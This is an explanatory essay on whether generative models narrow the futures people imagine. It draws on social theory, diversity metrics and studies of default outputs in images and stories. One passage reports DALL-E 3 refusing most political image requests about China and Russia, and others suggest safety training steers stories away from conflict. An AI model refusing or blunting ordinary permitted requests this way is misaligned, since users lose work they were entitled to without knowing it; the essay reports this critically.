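# Do generative models narrow the futures people imagine? Default outputs, convergence and ways to keep variety

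## Imagined futures, default outputs and how sameness is measured

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, pictures or other material in response to a written request. Many people now write, design and plan with the same few models, and researchers have begun to ask whether their work is growing more alike as a result. People who use these models to imagine their own future, or that of the place where they live, may also imagine a narrower range of possibilities as a group.

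The request "draw my town in 2050" specifies a medium, a date and, loosely, a place. It leaves open whether the town has grown or emptied, who is out in the street, what those people live on, who owns the buildings, how far the sea has come in, and whether the sun is shining. A written answer can skip most of these details, but a picture can't, because leaving people out shows an empty street. The model fills in whatever the request leaves open, and the details it supplies are its default output. A user who dislikes the result can ask again, which is usually enough for one person. The problem arises when thousands of people in different towns send similar requests and all get the same details. Researchers call this growing similarity between the outputs of different people, or of different models, homogenization.

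The drawing is also an imagined future, meaning a picture, story or scenario of how a person's life, a place or a society could turn out. Social scientists have been interested in imagined futures since long before computers could produce them, mainly because they think such images affect what people do.

### Why images of the future affect action

The sociologist Jens Beckert (2013) argues in *Imagined futures* that "it is the images of the future that shape present decisions". He calls these images, together with beliefs about how those futures will come about, fictional expectations, which "do not have to be true but must be convincing". Standard economic theory instead describes people who know the possible outcomes of a choice, attach probabilities to them and calculate the best option. Beckert doubts that anyone can do this for the decisions that matter most, since the outcomes depend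 on future inventions and on what other people will choose.

His best-known case dates from July 2012, at the height of the European debt crisis, when Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Interest rates on Greek and Portuguese debt fell at once. In *Fictional expectations and the crisis of contemporary capitalism*, Beckert (2016) points out that the speech changed what investors expected without changing either country's economic situation. The example is not purely about expectations, though, because the bank could buy bonds and so had the means to keep its promise. Beckert would probably accept this, since he ties expectations closely to power and writes that power in the economy means "my stories count!"

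Sheila Jasanoff, who founded a school of research on science and society at Harvard, studies imagined futures at the scale of nations. She defines "sociotechnical imaginaries" as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", as quoted in the British Society for Literature and Science's book review *Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim (eds), Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2017). These visions rest on shared ideas of the social order that science and technology can bring about. The concept began with a narrower focus on nationhood, according to *Shaping the future*, by Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne. An early project plan, *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, set out to compare the United States, South Korea and Germany. Governments use such visions to win support for spending on science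 and technology; they "help justify new investments", according to the Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*. The concept is meant to explain why some visions gain backing at the expense of others. Imaginaries can also "naturalize" a way of thinking about possible worlds, according to the program's *Methodological Pointers*, so that people stop noticing that it was one option among several.

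By this definition, a picture of a town on somebody's phone is not a sociotechnical imaginary, because no institution backs it and nobody has performed it in public. It could become material for one if enough people saw it and took it for the obvious picture.

In *Why Imagine The Future*, Boulding summarizes the ideas of Fred Polak, the Dutch scholar whose work she translated. In her summary, the human ability to form images of something "totally other" than the present is "the key dynamic of history", and societies that lose it "live bounded by the present". This is a sweeping reading of several civilizations, and the direction of cause is hard to establish because a rising society has good reason to picture its future brightly. Boulding also writes that imagined utopias show the same themes across cultures and centuries, "a clean, green world of abundance, joyfully shared by men and women".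 She finds this reassuring. It also means that people converged on green cities without software, so similar green cities from a model are not enough to show narrowing. That would require knowing what the same people would have drawn without the model.

The anthropologist Arjun Appadurai argues in *The Capacity to Aspire* (2004) that imagining a future takes practice, which some people get more of than others. He calls the capacity to aspire "a navigational capacity", a kind of map that connects a concrete want, such as a tin roof or a doctor for one's child, with wider ideas of a good life and the steps in between. Richer people have tried more of the routes and told one another how it went. Poorer people have had fewer chances to experiment, which leaves them with "a more brittle horizon of aspirations", though Appadurai is explicit that he is not describing a cognitive deficit. His evidence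 comes from fieldwork with an alliance of housing activists in Mumbai, which won a contract to build community toilets on a scale that the city had previously reserved for private developers and government bodies. Slum dwellers had to plan with engineers and persuade banks, and in his account their capacity to aspire grew through that work. If he is right, people develop this capacity far less by being given a ready-made picture of the future than by working one out themselves.

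Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, collected images of the future from company plans, laws, science fiction, opinion polls and his own students. He concluded that nearly all of them fall into four types, which *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (Dator, 2009) describes as follows.

| Type of future | What happens | Why some people expect it or want it |
|---|---|---|
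| Continued growth | The economy keeps expanding | Governments, schools and firms exist largely to bring it about |
| Collapse | Society breaks down or falls back to a simpler stage | Resources run out or disaster strikes; some would welcome an end to the rat race |
| Discipline | People organize life around survival, fair distribution or a shared creed | Growth looks unsustainable, or destroys things they value more |
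| Transformation | Technology changes life and humanity itself | Robotics, AI and genetic engineering make the old order obsolete |

Dator writes that "there is no single future 'out there' to be predicted". His four types of future differ in their assumptions about how the world works, and he does not count high, medium and low forecasts of the same variables as alternatives.

He also found that most people, when first asked about the future, assume that "whatever is happening now will continue". The philosophers Fazelpour and Magnani, who coined the term "aspirational harm" for damage to people's ability to imagine possible selves and alternative futures, make a similar point in *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025). They argue that people attend to only a narrow subset of the very many possibilities they could entertain, and that the stories and images around them help select it. A model's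 default output therefore competes with a human default, which may be no wider than the model's.

### Varied futures and shared futures

One argument for variety is that it helps people prepare. In *The Workflow as Medium*, Ackerman (2025) describes strategic foresight as mapping several futures so that people can make more resilient choices today. A town that has only pictured growth will not have thought about where to put people when the river rises. Dator goes further, claiming that in the long run all four of his types are equally probable. He offers no calculation for this, and the claim works better as a reason to give each type equal attention in a workshop than as a forecast. At the opening of the Hawaii 2050 project in August 2006, his colleagues turned four large rooms into four versions of the islands, with sounds, objects and "representatives from the future". They led more than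 500 citizens into one room without preparation, and after 45 minutes into a second, quite different one. Dator describes the procedure but does not say whether the participants planned any better afterwards.

Variety also matters for political choice, because people who have seen only one future have no alternatives to choose from. It protects minority hopes as well. Appadurai notes that a poor Tamil peasant woman's idea of the good life may be as far from that of a cosmopolitan woman in Delhi as from that of an equally poor woman in Tanzania. A picture that averaged the three women's ideas would not match any of them.

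But a shared picture of the future is useful when a town has to commit to a whole project, such as a tram line. *Featured Panel*, the description of a session on Beckert's book at the Society for the Advancement of Socio-Economics (SASE), argues that collectively held images free people from "paralyzing doubt" and let them commit money and coordinate decisions, even when the expectations later prove wrong. Beckert cites the Greek foreign minister Nikos Kotzias, who said in 2015 that the worst effect of the crisis was that people had stopped dreaming about the future.

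But shared pictures of the future also carry a risk. Beckert gives the example of Greek bonds, which investors agreed until 2010 were hardly riskier than German ones. The risks did stay similar while everyone believed this, but then investors all lost that belief together.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they can apply at different moments. In Dator's process, people live through several futures before they settle on a preferred one. A group that has argued over four futures and picked one shares a goal. If its members had instead each received the same picture of the future separately, none of them would have weighed an alternative, and they might not know that the others had the same picture.

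### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This random choice, called sampling, is why the same request can produce different answers. Many image generators instead start from random visual noise and turn it step by step into a picture that fits the request, so different noise leads to a different picture.

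Temperature is a setting that makes the choice of the next token more or less random. Suppose a model has written "In 2050 the roofs are covered in" and, at temperature 1, has only three possible continuations: "gardens" (60%), "panels" (30%) and "washing" (10%). The software divides each token's score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at a temperature of 2, about 47%, 33% and 19%. "Washing" is now almost twice as likely as at temperature 1, but "gardens" is still the most likely because temperature never changes the order of the options. Raising the temperature also makes every unlikely token more probable, including those that make no sense, so at high settings the text becomes incoherent.

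The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, after which it can continue a passage in many voices, helpful or not. In post-training, they show the model examples of good answers. They then typically have people compare pairs of answers, use those judgements to build an automatic scoring system, and adjust the model so that its answers score higher. This makes the answers more helpful and more agreeable to human raters. Post-training is also one suspected cause of mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few typical answers when many good ones exist.

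### Measuring sameness across a group

A reader can judge the originality of a single text, such as one description of a future town. Collective diversity measures how much the outputs of a whole group differ from one another, so it can't be judged from one text. *The convergence paradox* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a statistic that researchers compute over a set. Each text can therefore improve while the set becomes less varied.

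To compute such a statistic, researchers first turn each text or image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A trained network produces the list, which usually has hundreds or thousands of entries, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can think of each list as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

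The top line multiplies the matching numbers of a and b and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. A value of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance, and the mean pairwise distance is the average of that distance over every pair in the group. A higher mean indicates more collective diversity.

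An invented example shows the arithmetic. Four people each describe their town in 2050, first alone and then with a model's help. Each description's embedding has only five numbers, which stand for water, housing, farming, decline, and solar power with gardens. The numbers in real embeddings don't have such readable labels. A reader scores each description out of ten.

| | Alone | Embedding | Mark | With a model | Embedding | Mark |
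|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | People cross the flooded harbour by boat. | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | Solar ferries cross the flooded harbour, past terraces of hanging gardens. | 1, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 7 |
| Ben | The offices are flats now. | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | Families live in the old office towers, behind solar glass and balcony gardens. | 0, 1, 0, 0, 2 | 7 |
| Chi | Farms on the ring road feed the town. | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 4 | Wheat grows down the old ring road, between solar canopies and public gardens. | 0, 0, 1, 0, 2 | 8 |
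| Dov | Half the houses stand empty. | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5 | Half the houses stand empty, but solar lamps still light the gardens between them. | 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 | 8 |

Without the model, Ana and Ben have no number in common, so their similarity is 0 and their distance is 1. With the model, the top line of the formula is 2 × 2 = 4. Each arrow has length √5, so the bottom line is √5 × √5 = 5. The similarity is therefore 0.8 and the distance 0.2. Over all six pairs, the mean distance falls from 0.88 to 0.20, while the average mark rises from 4 to 7.5, and all four people have reason to be pleased.

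If only Ana had used the model, the mean distance would have stayed at 0.88, because nobody else's town would have had solar panels and gardens. The loss of variety appears only when several people get help from the same model, and none of them could detect it by reading their own text.

The example also shows a weakness of the method. Ben and Dov are the most similar pair with the model's help, at 0.91, although Ben's town has housed families in its office towers and half of Dov's is deserted. Shared style and props can hide a real difference in content. Actual embeddings can also miss short but decisive changes. For example, "the council owns every home" and "one company owns every home" will usually land close together because they share a topic and most of their words, though they describe very different politics. Conversely, a town with flying taxis, one with a spaceport and one with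 a giant fish farm may have very different embeddings, yet all count as continued growth in Dator's scheme. To catch such cases, researchers have to sort the texts by content, for instance into Dator's four types, and count how many fall into each. But they must choose the categories beforehand and may leave out the one that matters.

An average can also hide divisions within a group. If two people describe one town in identical terms and two others describe a completely different one in identical terms, the mean distance is 0.67. Four people who all differ moderately from one another can also score 0.67. A high score does not imply quality either, because strings of random words can lie far apart. The figure means little by itself, since another embedding model would give a different value. It becomes informative when compared with the same measure for people who had no AI, such as those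 who imagined Boulding's recurring green utopias.

The variety people notice can differ from the variety a model can produce. In a conceptual analysis without new data, Cao and colleagues describe a writer who always words her requests the same way, gets similar drafts and decides that the model can do only one kind of thing, although a different wording would have given her plenty of variety. Another writer gets varied drafts but notices only their polish. Cao and colleagues suggest that a product team whose members all ask in similar ways may make the first writer's mistake together, concluding that it has seen every option and ending its search, however wide the model's actual range.

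## What models depict by default: schoolgirls in 2040 and stories for 236 countries

Researchers study a model's default output by sending it short requests and looking for what recurs. Two studies from 2025 did this. One asked for a picture of the future, and the other asked for stories for nearly every country. Neither compared the results with what people would produce from the same request, though other researchers have made that comparison with different material.

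### Iranian schoolgirls in 2040

Fazelpour and Magnani used ChatGPT to ask DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, for a picture of "Iranian girls standing in front of their school in 2040", and tried some variations on the wording. The pictures combined much more advanced technology with today's dress rules and political order. The girls had holographic tablets and high-tech uniforms, drones flew around them, and the school had prominent green architecture.

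Next to these pictures, Fazelpour and Magnani print news coverage of Iranian schoolgirls in the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022. The protesters opposed both the law that makes women cover their hair and wider restrictions on women's and human rights. The sociologist Asef Bayat described their aim as reclaiming "a normal life" that elderly clerics had denied them. Someone with that aim would expect 2040 to differ from the present mainly in who decides what a girl wears, and might not care about new technology such as drones that deliver books.

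The headscarves were in the text before DALL-E drew anything. ChatGPT appears to first expand a user's request into a longer description, and Fazelpour and Magnani reproduce two of these descriptions. One includes school walls that change color with the temperature and hijabs with interactive displays. The other includes "modern and stylish" hijabs, solar panels and smart streetlights.

Fazelpour and Magnani call this an informal test, not an audit of a particular model, and they don't report how many pictures they made. Because the request names girls and their school, the absence of boys is little evidence of segregated schooling. The headscarves are better evidence, because the request doesn't mention clothes. But some women cover their hair by choice, and a girl in a headscarf could live in a country that had repealed its headscarf law years before. The pictures suggest an unchanged Iran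 only because the same clothing appears repeatedly.

The possible causes Fazelpour and Magnani list are the training data, the preferences of the people who rated the model's answers, the expansion step, and safeguards that treat technological change as more neutral than political change. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues have since tested the expansion step on a large scale in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026). They sent 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room", to DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, each once without a country and then in 31 combinations of language and place. All three systems rewrite the request before drawing, and ordinary users usually can't see the new text or turn the rewriting off.

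For each place, Urman and colleagues measured the embedding distance between the rewritten text and the rewritten text for the same scene with no country named. The United States was closest to the default, at 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, and Finland reached 0.47. Some distance is reasonable, since a Finnish living room needn't look like a Texan one, but it is harder to justify the same few words appearing whatever the topic. Finnish scenes included snow, pine and birch even when they were about advertising or politics, and Saudi scenes included deserts, palms and long robes. The rewritten text for an opposition politician in Australia included a koala in the foreground.

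To test whether the rewriting caused the stereotypes in the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten requests to two image generators that don't rewrite requests. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian pictures only with the rewritten requests. India was a partial exception, because bindis and dhotis appeared with both versions. The study did not include Iran or scenes set in the future, but the same comparison would show whether the headscarves in the 2040 pictures came from ChatGPT's description or would have appeared without it.

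Safeguards also restrict what some models depict. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political requests about mainland China and 50% of those about Russia, against fewer than 17% for English-speaking countries. Imagen 4 refused no requests, and GPT-Image-1.5 refused at most a fifth on any topic, without a marked bias against particular countries. A user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing, but a cheerful picture that leaves politics out gives no sign of the omission.

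Two other image tests suggest that the pattern extends beyond DALL-E. In *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (2025), all three models tested gave Western countries more political symbols and Eastern countries more cultural ones. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found that five image models drew scenes much like American ones when the request named no country. The first study suggests that users who do name a country may get touristic images instead.

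### Aspirational affordances and aspirational harm

Fazelpour and Magnani use the schoolgirl pictures to illustrate an argument about how such images may affect people. The argument starts from the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that a thing offers to a particular person. Stairs offer a way up to some people but not to a wheelchair user. The term "aspirational affordance" applies this idea to hopes, because shared concepts, images and stories make some aspirations easier to form and others harder.

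The argument builds on their point that the images and stories around people influence which possibilities they consider. People recall familiar possibilities more easily, and possibilities that come to mind easily tend to seem more likely. How likely a future seems affects whether people feel hope or despair about it, and so whether they work towards it. If models supply a growing share of the images and keep leaving out the same possibilities, fewer people will consider them.

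Films and advertisements have always had this kind of influence, so Fazelpour and Magnani give three reasons for looking at AI separately. One is that AI's influence may be stronger and is less public. A chatbot adapts its answers to the user, who may treat it as a tutor, a life coach or even a romantic partner. Nobody else sees these conversations, whereas a billboard advertisement is open to public argument.

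They also call the influence ecological, meaning that it changes the whole setting in which people make images and stories. Novelists, advertisers, game designers and scientists now use these models, so people who never open a chatbot still encounter the models' defaults, usually without knowing it. The influence is also concentrated, because a few companies control the main systems. An accidental pattern in a dominant model's output can become the norm, whereas an odd ideal in one magazine does little harm when other magazines print different ones.

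The point about personal adaptation is in tension with the worry about sameness, because a system that adapted fully to each user would give two schoolgirls two different futures. Fazelpour and Magnani answer that personalization still selects from what one company's model can produce, and that computing power and data remain concentrated even when model weights are freely available. This is plausible, but it depends on how much models vary in practice, which their paper doesn't measure.

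The harm they describe differs from two kinds that AI bias researchers already study. Their example is a language model that links "computer scientist" with men.

| Kind of harm | What goes wrong | What the model's bias does |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | The output demeans, stereotypes or erases a group | Women appear less capable of technical work |
| Allocative | A group gets less than its fair share of resources or opportunities | Hiring software takes a woman with the right training for a teacher and rules her out |
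| Aspirational | People lose images and stories that they need to imagine what they or their society could become | Girls, and everyone around them, find it harder to picture a woman in the job |

Fazelpour and Magnani argue that the problem in the last row can arise without the one in the first, and they give cases in which nobody is demeaned. Suppose a model keeps showing women as caring and nurturing. The pictures may be flattering, and even statistically accurate, but they offer little help to a woman who wants to imagine being something else. Or suppose a careers chatbot encourages girls to go into science, but every role model it offers is a resilient woman who thrives among men. Women are well represented, but a girl who doesn't recognize herself in that type gains nothing. The schoolgirl pictures are a similar case, since they don't insult Iranians and the school looks splendid.

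On this account, an insulting picture is a representational harm as soon as it exists, whatever anyone goes on to believe, while missing images cause an aspirational harm only if they undermine a group's ability to imagine. Establishing that second harm requires evidence about the people who see the pictures, however many pictures are collected. Fazelpour and Magnani acknowledge this, citing research in which biased portrayals by AI did not reliably predict what viewers came to believe. They stress that a viewer's existing attitudes, skills and circumstances also matter. For example, a college advertisement may present a fulfilling career, but whether a reader takes up the idea depends on money, schooling and support.

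By the same reasoning, the schoolgirls who joined the protests are probably least at risk from these pictures, since they already had a clear idea of a different Iran and would notice its absence. A child with less settled ideas, or a foreigner who knows the country only from such images, seems more at risk. To test this, an experiment would have to show people different versions of Iran in 2040 and then ask them to imagine the country themselves.

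### Stories for 236 countries

Stories are a harder test of a model's defaults than pictures in one respect, because a plot has to specify what changes and who causes it. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, examined the plots that OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini produces for different nationalities. They used the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", changing the nationality for each country. In January 2025 they collected 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all, and in February they added 50 with no nationality specified. They included the word "potential" because without it the model had summarized existing novels in early trials, and in later ones it usually wrote in the country's own language.

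The collection is about as long as 200 novels. Rettberg and Wigers counted words across all of it ("heart" was the most frequent) and closely read the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories. They also sampled stories from many other countries and found that the content began to repeat after about ten stories from any one country.

In the typical American story, a woman leaves a stressful life in the big city and returns to her small hometown. The town is in trouble, perhaps because a developer wants to demolish the old buildings or because people have lost touch with their history. She organizes a community event, the town revives, and she decides to stay. The titles of 23 of the 50 American stories begin with "The Last Train".

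The Norwegian version adds a fjord and a forest spirit, who warns the heroine that people and nature have fallen out of balance. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories are titled "The Whispering Pines". In one story for Ghana, smartphones and the lure of the city have made young people forget their traditions, so the protagonist holds a festival and teaches everyone the old dances. Rettberg, who works in Bergen, points out that Askeladden, the hero of the best-known Norwegian folktales, instead leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

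The declining village in these stories recovers by getting back something it had lost, which is what Rettberg and Wigers mean by stability over change. The formula is hardest to maintain in the stories for places at war. In many of the Israeli stories, the opponent is a property developer or an unnamed group of masked people, and neighbours settle the matter locally through friendship. The Palestinian stories do include soldiers and army patrols, and their characters "stand" together far more often than those of any other country, usually near an olive tree. In one of them, soldiers drive the villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals, people around the world protest in support, and eventually a peace agreement lets everybody go home. The story spends little time on how this large political change came about. Another Palestinian story ends with the soldiers back and nothing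 resolved.

Rettberg and Wigers tested one model, a small and cheap one that OpenAI has since replaced several times. They didn't count how many of the 11,800 stories follow the plot, so their claim that it dominates everywhere is based on close reading of stories from four countries and samples from others. They also didn't ask people to write stories for the same request, which may itself encourage heritage. Someone who has to make a story recognizably Norwegian in 1,500 words will probably include a fjord too. Some Indian stories depart from the pattern because the heroine wants to leave her village for an education, though many of these heroines return.

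Above all, nobody asked the model that wrote the country stories to depict the future. When Fazelpour and Magnani specified a date, they got gadgets everywhere, whereas in the Ghanaian story gadgets draw young people away from their village. So the two studies did not find one default vision of society. In Dator's scheme of four futures, the schoolyard of 2040 is closest to continued growth, and the revived village is closer to discipline, in which people organize life around shared values. In both, existing institutions mostly stay in place while something else improves.

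Earlier models may have made little use of a date. In *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, Kozachek (2026) had the three models write future scenarios from human-made examples, then asked specialists in foresight and AI whether they could tell the difference. Scenarios from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were hard to distinguish from human ones. But none of the three models, which are now several generations old, could tell time horizons apart or work out how a nearer future would differ from a more distant one.

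### The same request to people and to models

Like Boulding's green utopias, the small-town plot might be what people come up with anyway. Rettberg and Wigers cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 films from Hallmark, an American channel known for sentimental romances. In 40% of them, the heroine returned to the small town where she grew up.

In *Experimental Narratives*, Beguš (2023) compares stories by people and models on a somewhat futuristic subject. In June 2019, before the public had access to capable language models, she asked 250 American crowdworkers to continue a story in which a human creates an artificial human. In half the cases the creator falls in love with the creation, and in the other half somebody else does. In March 2023 she gave the same two openings to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and collected 40 stories from each.

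Both groups wrote about science and technology, although the plot comes from the ancient myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor. The people explored more themes. Loneliness appeared in 25 of their stories and grief in 11, including one in which a man buys an android the clothes his dead partner used to wear. Others wrote about violence, obsession or society's disapproval. Several stories opened in the middle of the conflict, including one that begins "Sam didn't know she wasn't human."

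The GPT stories tended to start with "Once upon a time" and a brilliant scientist in a gleaming invented city, and to end with the moral that love knows no boundaries. Most presented the love affair as a sign of progress, and it rarely failed. The GPT-3.5 stories hardly differed from one another. GPT-4 occasionally did better, with a blackmail plot or a creator who wants to become immortal to stay with his android.

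On gender, though, the models' stories were less traditional than the people's. The creator was a woman in 25% of the GPT stories and 10% of the human ones. Same-sex relationships appeared in a quarter of GPT-4's stories and 7.3% of the crowdworkers'. A model's defaults can be conventional in plot but unconventional in social roles. This complicates the general claim that models reproduce the status quo, and makes the unchanged dress code in the 2040 pictures look less like a fixed property of AI. Beguš suspects that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be more egalitarian. If so, a developer's choices can affect which parts of society a model depicts as changeable.

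The comparison has weaknesses. The crowdworkers were all American, they wrote their stories four years before the models generated theirs, and 11 of them pasted in material from the internet. Beguš also judged most of the themes herself instead of computing a measure of similarity. Comparing 250 authors with two models does reflect how people use the models, since 250 people who gave the task to GPT-4 would all have received stories from the same model.

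Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, repeated this kind of comparison with much stronger models and a stricter method. They took 44 story ideas from a Reddit forum for amateur writers, along with short stories people had posted in reply. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote two stories for each idea. The test was to decide which of two stories had a plot more similar to that of a third.

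An automatic method based on embeddings chose which of two stories was more similar to a first story, and it agreed with human judges on 82% of a sample of 100. When the first story was by a person and the choice was between another person's story and a model's, the method chose the other person's story only 30.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the first story was by a model, the method chose a second story by the same model 80 to 90% of the time for most of the larger models. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that the leading models write something close to an average human story, which resembles any given person's story fairly well, so a collection of such stories varies less than a human collection. The ideas from Reddit were also more specific than "a potential Norwegian story", so vague requests can't fully explain the sameness.

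### Whether the defaults persist in 2026

Models also default to idyllic, pre-modern settings when the request names no nationality that might suggest heritage. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the open model OLMo, using five minimal requests such as "Write a story." A lighthouse appears in 51% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. Of the stories from Claude, 56% are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Other common occupations are clockmaker, baker, fisherman and librarian. The models tested are the smaller ones in their families, but Hamilton and Mimno observed the same behaviour in the larger ones.

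Hamilton and Mimno also looked into where the lighthouse comes from, and found evidence against a common explanation, suggested by Rettberg and Wigers, that language models amplify what is typical in their training text and drop the unusual. "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, and it is rare on the web too. They could also search OLMo's training data, because its developers publish it. Of the nearly 79,000 stories in OLMo's post-training data, only about 4% contain any of the 11 words that mark a lighthouse story. The share rises from 3% in the example answers to 8% in the comparisons between answers and 11% in the final stage. Most of the other stories are fan fiction or similar writing, some of it obscene.

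Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but haven't tested, that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and leaves them a small stock of harmless stories to imitate. Rettberg and Wigers suspected something similar about their own collection, since developers train models to avoid violence, hatred and extremism, which are subjects that novels deal with. If this is right, such training may also lead a model asked for a future with a revolution to describe a festival instead.

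Some details of the 2025 findings do not hold up. Rettberg and Wigers found no character development in their stories, but *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), which covers models from four families, reports that characters in the models' stories are more likely to be dynamic than those in human stories. Typically, a character begins sad and ends joyful, which can happen in a village where nothing else changes. The return to a small town is not universal either. The most popular Chinese models also produce plots that closely resemble one another, according to *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), but in their plots a hero sets out, defeats the enemy and triumphs.

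Some defaults are also easy to remove. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that changing how the software picks names eliminated 89% of the repetition of names across 44,782 stories in four languages. A story can still keep its default setting when the character's name changes.

For pictures, the largest recent test concerns values. De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, asked four models for people who have or lack some quality, such as "a successful person". They made 50 pictures for each of 140 requests with each model, 28,000 in total, and sorted them into 56 kinds of situation, such as office work. Then they computed an effective number of situations for each request:

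effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is the share of the pictures that show one situation. Suppose 30 of 50 pictures show an office and the other 20 are split equally among four other situations. The shares are 0.6 and four times 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.40, so the effective number is 1/0.40, or 2.5. Because the office is so common, the five situations provide only as much variety as two or three equally common ones.

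The models averaged 3.46. For comparison with people, De Rosa Palmini and colleagues used an existing survey in which participants from several cultures listed typical situations where a value mattered to them. Their answers averaged 15.20. People connected success with athletic training, exams and promotion, while 63% of the models' pictures of it showed a man in a suit at an office desk. The gap probably overstates the difference, because listing situations in words invites more variety than drawing one successful person, but this seems unlikely to explain all of a more than fourfold gap. The newer models had narrower ranges. Stable Diffusion 3.5, the oldest of the four, had the widest at 5.34, and the other three, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, were between 2.66 and 3.13.

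Models from late 2025 and early 2026 still had narrow defaults in both stories and pictures. It is less certain whether the particular default in the schoolgirl pictures persists, because none of the 2026 tests asked models to depict a future. The closest evidence is what the pictures of values leave out. Adults make up 91% of the people in the pictures of positive values, and children almost never appear as successful or free. The models drew women more often for freedom, pleasure and enjoying life than for success, and the usual scenes for pleasure and enjoying life were beaches and luxury at home. People acting together for a common cause were largely absent.

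## Why different models give similar answers

If each company's model had its own defaults, people could recover some variety by using different ones, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek, to draw the town of 2050. Several research groups have tested this by giving the same open questions to many models. They agree that different companies' models often give similar answers, but disagree about how similar the answers are and whether the similarity is increasing.

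### The Artificial Hivemind study

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 37,426 short English messages to GPT-4 from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They had another model pick out the messages with many acceptable answers, and called the resulting 26,070 open-ended questions Infinity-Chat. About 58% of the questions ask for creative writing, 15% ask for brainstorming, and 22% involve hypothetical scenarios, the category closest to imagined futures. A question can belong to several categories.

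They then gave 100 of these questions to more than 70 models, and the main results cover 25 of them. Each model answered each question 50 times at temperature 1. For every question, Jiang and colleagues computed the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. Within a single model, this average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with the pair of DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max at the top. Answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

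One user asked for a short description of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, made by companies on different continents, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave identical mottos for a social media page about wealth and self-help, which is less surprising because the same company made both.

The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models and saw two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They had Claude Fable 5 read each answer and note what it compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and the weaver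 in 13.6%, and some answers offered several comparisons. In answers from 43 of the original models, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's was 3.3%. So the models had one dominant metaphor and dozens of rare ones. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it makes the models' answers look more alike than most of those topics would.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection concerns the baseline similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, which comes from answers to unrelated questions. Two answers to the same question share a topic, a tone and often a length, so their embeddings are close even when the ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this by comparing answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of these pairs exceeded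 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real, but much of the gap between the baseline and 0.8 exists because the answers address the same question. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the unrelated answers as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

The models also remain partly distinguishable. For each question, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 answers that were most similar to one another and found that they came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, and one if each model gave only its own distinct kind of answer.

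Neither study included answers from people. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, dating back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so a model that produces it may be giving the answer most people would give. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for three of the questions, but stopped because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

### Creativity tests with people and models

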